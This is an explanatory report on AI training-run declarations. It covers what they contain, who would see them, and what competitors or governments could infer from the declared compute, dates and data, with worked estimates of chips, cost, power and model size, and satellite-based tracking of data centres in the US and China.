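# What AI training-run declarations reveal about national capabilities and company plans

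## What is a training-run declaration, and who would see it?

A training-run declaration is a formal statement in which an AI developer or a state gives a named recipient facts about a large training run, such as how much computing power it uses, when it starts and ends, and what data goes into it. Developers closely guard many of these facts. The declaration may be made before, during or after the run, and the recipient may be the developer's home government, another state, an international body or the public. The United States briefly required companies to give this kind of notice under Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on some version of these declarations.

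### Training runs and compute

A training run is the computation that turns data into an AI model. Engineers fix the model's design and choose a dataset, and then thousands of chips process the data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's *weights*, the numbers that hold what it has learned. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the part of AI development that uses the most computing power, or "compute". Researchers usually measure a run's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second.

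Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, one of the best AI chips of that time, performs at most 990 trillion operations per second. In a cost estimate, Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run gets about 30% of that peak, a share called the run's *utilisation*. At that rate, repeating the GPT-4 run would take more than 2,000 years on one chip and less than six weeks on 20,000.

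Training runs therefore use a *cluster*, a large number of chips wired together closely enough to work as one system. Twenty thousand H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting the power needed to cool them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, uses "cluster" for the computing equipment and "data centre" for the facility, which may house several clusters.

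A company uses its chips to train models, to run experiments, and to run finished models for customers. Engineers call this last use *inference*. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a reported ratio of training to inference compute of roughly one to four. So even a complete and accurate declaration of a training run can leave out most of a company's compute.

### Why governments count operations

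Governments care about the FLOP used in a training run because compute is a rough indicator of what the model will be able to do. The justification comes from *scaling laws*, the observed regularity that a model's error on its training task falls smoothly, roughly along a power law, as developers add compute, data and weights. Developers have acted on this regularity. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

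Compute also has practical advantages over other measures. Chips are physical and a large cluster is hard to hide, whereas anyone can easily copy an algorithm or a dataset. A developer also knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it begins, when there is no model yet to test. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses this last point to argue for compute thresholds, which allow a regulator to step in early. The European Union's AI Act uses such a threshold, presuming that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

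Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and it is getting rougher. Scaling laws predict average error much better than they predict particular skills, which can appear suddenly. Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10²³ operations to train. A developer can also increase capability after training, by letting the model reason for longer or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) illustrates this with a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that uses repeated inference. Every threshold regime in its survey attaches duties to training compute, and none attaches them to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large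 one for a fraction of the original cost.

Because of this erosion, a regulator who receives a bare FLOP figure today learns less about a model's danger than they would have in 2023. A competitor who steals the figure presumably learns less too, though how much anyone can infer from it is a separate question.

### What a declaration contains

Training-run declarations have no standard form. The most useful list of what one might contain is in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge and one of Sastry's co-authors. The paper builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that sixteen companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024. The companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training" where appropriate, and to be publicly transparent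 about how they did so, except where publication would increase risk or expose commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share what they could not publish with trusted actors such as their home governments. To show what this would mean in practice before a run starts, the paper lists eight items and gives reasons a company might not want the public to have each one.

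| Item | Likely objection to publishing it |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates of training | Commercial: hints at release dates, performance and costs |
| Expected compute, in FLOP | Commercial: performance and costs |
| Description of the training data | Commercial: shows rivals datasets they lack |
| Expected capability, and whether the model will approach a risk threshold | Commercial: performance and costs |
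| How the company will monitor capabilities and risks during the run | Security: may point to cyber weaknesses |
| Cluster location, ownership, energy source and total computing power | Commercial (costs) and security (a target for attack) |
| Physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures | Security: full details would help an attacker |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Little objection |

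Some of these objections are stronger than others. On data, Belfield reports the companies' claim that exclusive datasets give them a competitive advantage, but also the allegation that openness would expose scraped copyrighted material and give evidence to plaintiffs. He also doubts that a cluster's location can stay secret for long. He thinks a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for a frontier training run, and gas turbines and power lines are visible in satellite images. For the commercially sensitive items, he says only that someone has to weigh the harm to the company against the benefit to everyone else, and doesn't claim to have settled which is greater.

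A regulator can also check the first four items against one another. Under the scaling laws, a run of a given length, with given amounts of data and compute, should produce a model within a certain range of capability. The regulator therefore has some reason to believe a company's four answers if they are consistent, and reason to ask questions if they aren't. Withholding one item also protects less than it seems to, because a reader who has the other three can make a decent guess at the fourth.

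### Content, recipient and time

What a declaration reveals depends on what it contains, who receives it and when. People who argue about whether declarations are "too revealing" often have different contents, recipients or timing in mind.

Proposals vary widely in what a declaration would contain. Belfield's items would fit in a few pages of summary and forecast. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a declaration would include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Baker and colleagues go further and include the model's weights, because they want an outsider to be able to confirm that the run happened as described. A fuller declaration is harder to lie in but more damaging if stolen, because a thief who gets the weights has the model itself and not just a clue about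 it, such as a FLOP figure.

Choosing who receives a declaration can offset some of this. In Belfield's scheme, a company might tell the public only that its security meets its commitments, and tell its government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached and how. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national database that only approved officials may read, with a public search page where anyone can check whether a given model is in it. The draft treaty would send reports to an international body, which would pass on information about declared runs. Baker and colleagues would prefer that, as far as possible, no person reads the sensitive parts. The material would go into a computer that both sides have secured, which would output little more than whether the rules were followed.

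Existing practice is patchier than any of these designs. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, in *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public, but that current rules don't give independent evaluators an ongoing presence inside a developer during training. Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, has proposed giving evaluators that presence.

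Governments have even less in place for sharing declarations with each other. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for dangerous AI incidents, which is much narrower than a channel for training plans. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system that requires its own companies to report, even for this channel. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. An exchange of training-run declarations would presumably face the same problem.

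The value of a disclosed fact to competitors can also depend on when it is reported. Belfield would have companies report before a training run begins, while McKernon and colleagues would have them register a finished model before its release and review the entry twice a year. An expected completion date gives competitors a deadline to race against, but it is of little use to them once the model ships. A training method that rivals have yet to discover, however, may stay valuable well after the model built with it has gone on sale. Timing matters less for the eighth item on Belfield's list, the names of a model's testers. He expects few companies to object to naming them in advance, since they already do so in the documents they publish after training.

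### Company secrets and state secrets

People in this debate tend to conflate harm to firms with harm to countries. *Confidential business information* is information, such as a firm's costs or training methods, whose disclosure would damage the firm's competitive position. A *state secret* is information, such as the capacity of a military cluster, whose disclosure would damage a country's security, though a firm may have no stake in it.

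Baker and colleagues make a distinction that partly matches this difference, between declaring that one owns a cluster and declaring how one uses it. They consider declarations of use much more sensitive because, in their design, these contain a developer's core intellectual property, which would benefit anyone who obtained it. A declaration of ownership mostly shows where the machines are. An enemy could use that as a list of targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk. That precedent is encouraging, although the location of a missile base gives a rival little to copy.

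In frontier AI, the same document often contains both trade secrets and information that matters to national security. Sastry and colleagues observe that when a company keeps its methods and compute figures to itself, it protects its market position and also slows the spread of new capabilities to its country's geopolitical rivals. A leak to a domestic competitor hurts the company's market position, but a leak abroad can also help those rivals, which gives the home government its own reasons to object, whatever the company thinks. According to Baker and colleagues, international inspection regimes have historically had to avoid leaks that created serious security risks and, to a lesser extent, leaks of trade secrets. An AI agreement would have to guard against both, because private firms own so much of what it would cover.

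### The fear of leaks and the hope of warning

Training-run declarations could do harm even if nobody sets out to misuse them. Sastry and colleagues describe this risk in a survey of possible policies, including required reporting. The survey doesn't prescribe any of them, and its co-authors differ widely on which, if any, would be desirable. A regulator that collects reports from every leading developer would know more about the frontier than any single company, making it an unusually attractive target for commercial and state espionage. The information could also reach a competitor when an official leaves to work there. Whoever gets it would learn, among other things, how much investment it would take to reproduce a rival's model. Leaks would hurt the companies that reported honestly and could "undermine trust and exacerbate racing dynamics", which would make the next rule harder to agree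 on and could defeat the purpose of required reporting.

The least obvious step is how a leak leads to a race, which other authors explain. Belfield describes companies' concern that competitors who know their dates will change plans to beat them. McKernon and colleagues worry that developers who see each other's milestones will rush to reach them first and weaken safety features. Sastry and colleagues say a version of this could happen where security is poor or a rule requires too much information. They propose collecting less of it, sending it through secure channels and restricting who can read it.

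But declarations could keep governments from being surprised. Belfield writes that, until recently, a government would have first learned of a powerful new model from the company's blog post. Officials who find out that way can only react, and they may overreact. With warning, testers can book staff and cyber agencies can guard the cluster during the run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the underlying problem as information asymmetry: developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up and how their models did on internal tests, but policymakers often do not.

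Between states, the argument for declarations is that they reduce guesswork. A government that can see a rival's new data centres but doesn't know what they are for may assume the worst and build more of its own. Sastry and colleagues compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the United States to expand its own programme. Accurate declarations might have reduced that pressure.

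A single declaration could bear out both the fear and the hope, because the fear concerns unintended readers and the hope concerns intended ones. Better security would address the fear, but it would not help if an intended reader correctly understood an honest declaration and concluded that it needed to speed up. Sastry and colleagues expect transparency about compute to ease races in general, but they also acknowledge, citing a model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, that it could worsen them in certain cases.

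## What can an outsider calculate from declared compute, dates and data?

Suppose a company declares that it will train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days on 30 trillion *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. These numbers are realistic. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI models and hardware, estimates that training Grok 4 took about the same amount of compute. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and a year later its training run was still the largest that Epoch AI knew of.

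From the declared compute, dates and data, plus a few public facts about chips, an outsider can estimate how many chips the company is using, what the run costs, how much electricity it draws and how big the finished model will be. Estimating how good the model will be is much harder.

### Chips, money and power

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the company has to average about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to that of an H100, and the run achieves 40% utilisation, each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and the company needs about 145,000 chips.

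The declared facts don't include utilisation, so the outsider has to assume it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the institute fills gaps in its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. That range implies between 116,000 and 193,000 chips.

Multiplying chips by hours gives about 350 million chip-hours. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs roughly $700 million. Half as many chips running for twice as long would cost the same but draw half the power, so an outsider needs the dates to estimate power. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, and by another 1.08 for cooling and other overheads in a modern building. A 700-watt H100 therefore needs almost 1.4 kilowatts, and 145,000 of them need about 200 megawatts.

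| Assumed utilisation | Chips | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Power at 1.4 kW a chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 193,000 | 463 million | $926 million | 270 MW |
| 40% | 145,000 | 347 million | $694 million | 203 MW |
| 50% | 116,000 | 278 million | $556 million | 162 MW |

Grok 4 provides a check on the calculation above. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, cost about $490 million at rents of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour, and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is nearly 30% fewer chip-hours than the calculation gives for the same number of operations. The most likely explanation is that the run used 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier training runs now seem to use 8-bit. The Grok 4 figures imply that each chip performed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which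 would be an unusually high 57% of the 16-bit peak but a more ordinary 29% of the 8-bit peak. An outsider who guesses the wrong format can be off by a factor of two, a larger error than the full 30–50% range of utilisation allows. Epoch AI warns that its Grok 4 numbers rest on vague public statements by xAI, so the comparison is loose.

Developers have sometimes revealed this kind of information in passing. OpenAI mentioned in a blog post that it had trained an image model, iGPT-L, for "roughly 2500 V100-days". The V100 is an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI looked up the chip's speed, guessed the number format from the year, assumed 30% utilisation and estimated that the training took 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

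### The size of the model

The amount of data adds something that neither the FLOP figure nor the dates contain. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token:

C = 6ND

In the approximation C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction and each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much compute. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ operations by six times 30 trillion tokens gives about 2.8 trillion parameters.

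An outsider can then estimate the cost of serving the model to customers. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, or about 5.6 trillion operations per token. At 40% utilisation, a chip that rents for $2 an hour would produce a million tokens for about $8. Utilisation is usually much lower when a model writes an answer one token at a time, and at 10% the cost would be about $31. This is a rough estimate, but model size does seem to affect prices. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, ten times the price of GPT-4o, and *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, attributes the difference to its probable size. Anyone with the declaration could estimate the serving cost before training had finished, without waiting for the model to go on sale and its price to become public.

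An outsider can learn much more from the three numbers together than from any one of them. The FLOP figure alone would be enough to estimate the cost of the run, but not the size of the cluster or the model. The token count alone would be nearly useless. A company that declared its dates and tokens but left out the FLOP figure would hide little if its cluster visibly drew 200 megawatts. An outsider could divide that power by 1.4 kilowatts per chip to get the number of chips, then multiply by 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and by the length of the run in seconds to recover the missing figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

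Combining these figures may even give hints about things the company didn't declare. The imaginary model has only about 11 tokens per parameter. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that roughly 20 was the most efficient ratio for a conventional model, and developers who expect many customers often go well above that, because smaller models are cheaper to run. An outsider who knew this would suspect that the company planned to go through its data more than once, or to use much of the compute for something other than processing that data. If the company went through all the data twice, D would be 60 trillion and the estimate of N would fall to 1.4 trillion.

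### From compute to performance

Forecasts of performance start from the scaling laws. In a simple form, they look like this:

L = E + k · C⁻ᵃ

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, E is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. The exponent a is small. If it were 0.05, ten times as much compute would reduce the removable error by only about 11%.

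Buyers don't choose a model by its average error, so a forecaster also needs to predict test scores from compute. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses these curves to estimate how much compute an undisclosed training run used, based on the model's scores. An outsider who knew the declared compute could use the same curves to predict scores months before there was a model to test.

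The blogger tmychow applied the forward method to GPT-4.5 in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months, so training methods had presumably changed little between them. tmychow fitted a trend to the Llama models' scores and compute, then used it to extrapolate from GPT-4 to a model with ten times its compute. GPT-4.5 performed about as well as the trend predicted, if not better.

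But GPT-4.5 seems to have been a disappointment. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. The forecast was about right for GPT-4.5, but it would have misled anyone who used it to guess which company was ahead.

Predicting a model's performance from declared compute is hard partly because developers differ in *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of performance they get from each operation. A scaling law describes one method of building models, and a better method has a different curve. Epoch AI handles this by fitting its curves to models of similar efficiency after they are released, but an outsider reading a declaration doesn't know which method the developer is about to use.

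Inferring a rival's capability from its compute can lead to large errors. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, while the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so a 16-fold gap would correspond to a lag of about 21 months if compute were all that mattered. The comparison is crude, because national totals aren't single runs, and the institute attributes part of China's success to distillation from larger models. But it does suggest that compute alone isn't enough to determine a rival's capability.

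The calculation also depends on the model's design. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, the parameters are divided into many groups, or "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula C = 6ND then gives the number of *active* parameters, those used for any one token. If one parameter in eight were active, the imaginary model would have about 22 trillion in total, and storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of nearly 280 H100s rather than 35. The two models would have the same declared compute, dates and data, but could differ considerably in performance and running costs.

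### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the most awkward case for forecasts from compute. Each earlier generation of GPT had taken about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP on that trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, even though GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. The exact figures are uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published them.

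Epoch AI's explanation concerns how developers divide a run. During *pre-training*, a long stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In *post-training*, developers refine it, now largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers to difficult problems. Until recently, most language models got about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make much larger amounts of post-training effective, and Epoch AI estimates that a developer using these methods could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

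Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The new methods would give the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies with the benchmark. But even a much smaller saving would make a forecast based on total FLOP unreliable, because post-training, the part of the run that mattered most, would add little to the total.

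OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken more experiments, specially designed training problems and time than the company could manage under pressure from competitors. GPT-5's lower FLOP figure therefore reflected a shortage of time and a better use of compute, and a rival would have been badly wrong to read it as a sign that OpenAI was running out of chips. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments.

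A declaration might cover only the final training run, which may account for a small part of a company's spending on research compute. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the last two both Chinese companies. If the imaginary company's $700 million run were its only large one that year, those ratios would imply that it spent $3 billion to $7 billion on research compute in total.

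A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and it isn't obvious whether the compute that went into the large model should count towards the smaller one's total, so two honest companies could declare very different totals for much the same work.

This gap between compute and performance may narrow. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers can scale up such post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate it soon takes a significant share of training compute, and any further growth has to come out of the whole compute budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. If post-training comes to take a large share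 of every run, total FLOP should again be a better guide to performance. It would be a worse guide to model size, though, because less of the compute would go into training on the declared data. If half of the imaginary run's compute went to reinforcement learning, for example, the estimate of 2.8 trillion parameters would be twice the true number.

### What outsiders can already estimate

How much a declaration adds depends on what outsiders already know about the training run, which is often little. Epoch AI grades its estimates of training compute by the width of their 90% confidence intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31, so the top of a speculative range is nearly a thousand times the bottom. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware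 and the length of the run. An honest declaration of the FLOP would move an estimate into the "confident" group.

Estimates for the newest closed models are scarcer still. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, but the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4. It seems likelier that companies had stopped releasing enough detail for an estimate than that nobody had trained anything bigger.

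Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, which its analysts search for rows of backup generators, an electrical substation and large cooling units. They count and measure the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. A data centre in the United States normally also needs a local air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application often contains the generators' capacity, the owner's name and a floor plan. Epoch AI then estimates the chips inside from the power, using its records of which company bought which chips and assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale.

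Outsiders can estimate power surprisingly well. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its estimates of a site's computing power supply are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google building in Omaha, an estimate based on the fans gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building. Some estimates have been badly wrong, though. Analysts once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

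At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed 99 sites. It measures their chips in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would match their peak speed. These five had the most:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
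| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Figures like these go out of date quickly. An earlier version of the same Epoch AI page listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Epoch AI also estimates that the list covers only about 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. It gets the world total by counting chips as they leave the factory instead of looking for buildings. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) explains that the total came from financial reports and analysts' estimates because exact sales figures are often unavailable. Similar sources show what some developers spend. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts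 Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

A data centre's capacity sets only an upper limit on what its owner could train there, so none of this amounts to a training-run declaration. Running at 40% of its 8-bit peak, all of Colossus 2 could finish the imaginary company's run in five days, or do twenty times as much computation, about 10²⁸ FLOP, in 100 days. Its owner might equally be using it for thousands of small experiments, or to answer customers' questions. Epoch AI cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than inference or final training runs.

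A declaration would add little about the location and power of a large American cluster, which are mostly public. Companies can buy more detail from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells a data-centre model built partly on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A declaration would add more about a particular run's FLOP, dates and token count, which are much harder to get any other way. A regulator could also use the public estimates to check a declaration. For example, if a company declared a 200-megawatt run at a one-gigawatt site, the regulator could ask what the other 800 megawatts were being used for.

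### Chinese clusters

Analysts can photograph a data centre in Inner Mongolia as easily as one in Indiana, but they know much less about what it contains. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei site has 170 megawatts of power for computing and holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity in early November 2026. To judge whether each building was operating, analysts looked for coloured smears from spinning fans in satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside.

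Epoch AI had other evidence on the power supply. It put the cooling at 286 megawatts and compared this with 304 megawatts for the substation and 230 for the backup generators, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The chip count has weaker support, because Epoch AI inferred the types of chip from Huawei's sales and assumed that about 76% of the rack space was full, the reported average for the whole district.

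Ownership can be even less certain than the number of chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a larger site, also in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. It describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok.

National totals are even less certain. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies rent remotely, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. In a companion article for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino worked from what Chinese AI systems do and also got about 2.8 million. The two hadn't compared notes beforehand, so the agreement is striking, but both warn against making much of it. Zakaria is confident only that the number is right to within an order of magnitude.

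Corvino's method shows how much such a total can depend on one assumption. He estimates that China needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents for the work he can identify, then assumes that only 20% of all its chips are busy at any moment. He considers 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress puts it at 4.6 million. Part of the difference may be due to timing, since capacity is growing fast.

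The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's compute supply and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Satellites are of little help in measuring much of this supply. The rented chips are in other countries, in data centres that look the same from above whoever the customer is. Outsiders know less about Chinese developers' compute to begin with, so they would learn more from an accurate declaration by a Chinese developer than from the same declaration by an American one.

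### Would a gigawatt site give the run away?

Belfield doubts that a cluster's location can stay secret for long, and is right about the buildings. Two sites on Epoch AI's list have already passed a gigawatt, and outsiders can follow the construction of each one in satellite images from the time the land is cleared.

His conclusion that a gigawatt cluster implies a frontier training run is weaker. It assumes that a gigawatt is more than a company needs for inference, which may not stay true. A May 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A company with enough demand could fill a gigawatt site without training anything. Also, not every gigawatt site is a single cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them.

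A developer can also spread one run over several places. According to *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, has said that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than any one cluster could offer, so the company had to train it on several at once. Anyone looking for one enormous site would have missed that run or seen only part of it. Epoch AI also admits that analysts sometimes don't know who is using a building even when they know everything else about it, because AI companies rent much of their compute, often under secret deals.

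A frontier run doesn't yet need a gigawatt. The imaginary company's run, as large as any that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026, takes about 200 megawatts. In theory, even Huawei's Horinger site could do it in about 90 days at 40% of its 8-bit speed, or about 180 days if the chips had to train with 16-bit numbers. The same run would occupy about a tenth of the chips at Colossus 2, and nobody could tell from overhead images which chips it was using or when it started.

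## What would competitors learn about a company's plans?

Competitors would learn something new from a declared start date, because satellite images don't show when a training run starts. Suppose the imaginary company with the 100-day run declares on 1 March that training has begun. The run should finish around 9 June and, after some weeks of testing, the model should go on sale in the summer.

A competitor that hasn't begun its own run can't do much with a declaration, because a run of that size takes months. One with a model nearly ready can bring its launch forward, or offer customers long contracts before the declared model appears. Customers gain too, since anyone who expects a better model in August has a reason not to sign a two-year deal in May. Circumstantial evidence suggests that companies watch each other's dates. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's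 annual developer conference, although only OpenAI knows whether that was deliberate.

A declared date is useful to competitors only until the model ships. According to xAI's court filing *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company released four generations of its Grok model between November 2023 and July 2025, at intervals of nine, six and five months. A start date would have been useful for less time than those intervals. A series of declarations would be more useful, because competitors could learn how long the company usually takes to release a model after training ends.

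### Compute and expected capability

Competitors can use declared compute to estimate what the run cost and, if they also know the amount of data, what the model will cost to serve. They can then judge how far the company could cut its prices before losing money on each answer. A large customer could use the same estimate to bargain for a discount, and a cloud provider could use it to judge how badly the company needs chips.

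The estimate of serving costs stays useful while the model is on sale, though it becomes less accurate as chips improve. The training compute figure goes out of date sooner as a guide to how much others must spend to keep up. At the recent rate of growth, today's record will be a fifth of the record in a year.

A compute figure reveals much more if the company also declares the capability it expects, because together they show how efficient its methods are. Suppose a competitor's own methods would need 10²⁷ FLOP to reach the capability that the imaginary company expects from 5 × 10²⁶. The competitor learns that somebody has found a way to halve the compute, but not how. Knowing that there is a method to look for is useful until the method spreads. A company could avoid revealing most of this by declaring only a broad risk level, one of the forms Belfield suggests.

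### Data and clusters

A description of the training data could interest more people than any other item. Competitors would look for sources they had missed. Publishers and other data owners would see who was paying for material like theirs, and could ask for more money. Copyright holders would look for their own work. Even a general description may hint at a company's speciality. A large share of biological sequences, for example, would suggest an interest in drug discovery.

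How long this information stays valuable depends on whether others can get the data. In its filing, xAI gives the example of a developer that trains on legal material from the courts' own sites and from less obvious sources, such as the free website Justia. A competitor that read the name "Justia" could start collecting the same day, and the advantage would soon be gone. But if a company has an exclusive licence for a publisher's archive, naming the publisher reveals the deal without giving anyone else the archive. Legal exposure lasts longest, because copyright owners in the United States have three years to sue and many courts count from when the owner discovered the copying. A disclosure today could therefore lead to a claim over a model that the company has already retired.

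Cluster details reveal suppliers and spare capacity. The suppliers of large American sites are often public already. Spare capacity is harder to see from outside, but a competitor could subtract the declared run's power from the site's total to find the maximum left for serving customers or a second run. A chip supplier or landlord learns how soon the company is likely to need more chips or space. A site's location and ownership stay the same for years, but the spare capacity figure is out of date as soon as the run ends or another begins.

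Of the items in a declaration, companies therefore have the strongest reason to keep data secret long term and dates secret for a few months. They have only a weak reason to hide a large American cluster from competitors, though there may be security reasons to hide it.

### What companies publish now

The best-known refusal to publish such facts is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which cites competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training methods. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge the month the report came out that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition, though he expected it to become more important.

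Other companies have also become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on a hundred indicators of what they disclose about building and releasing their main models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may come from changes to the indicators and the list of companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and almost any declaration would include both.

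IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, but OpenAI or xAI might lose more by disclosing as much. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value assurances about where the data came from, and it isn't trying to train the most capable model in the world.

### xAI's case against California

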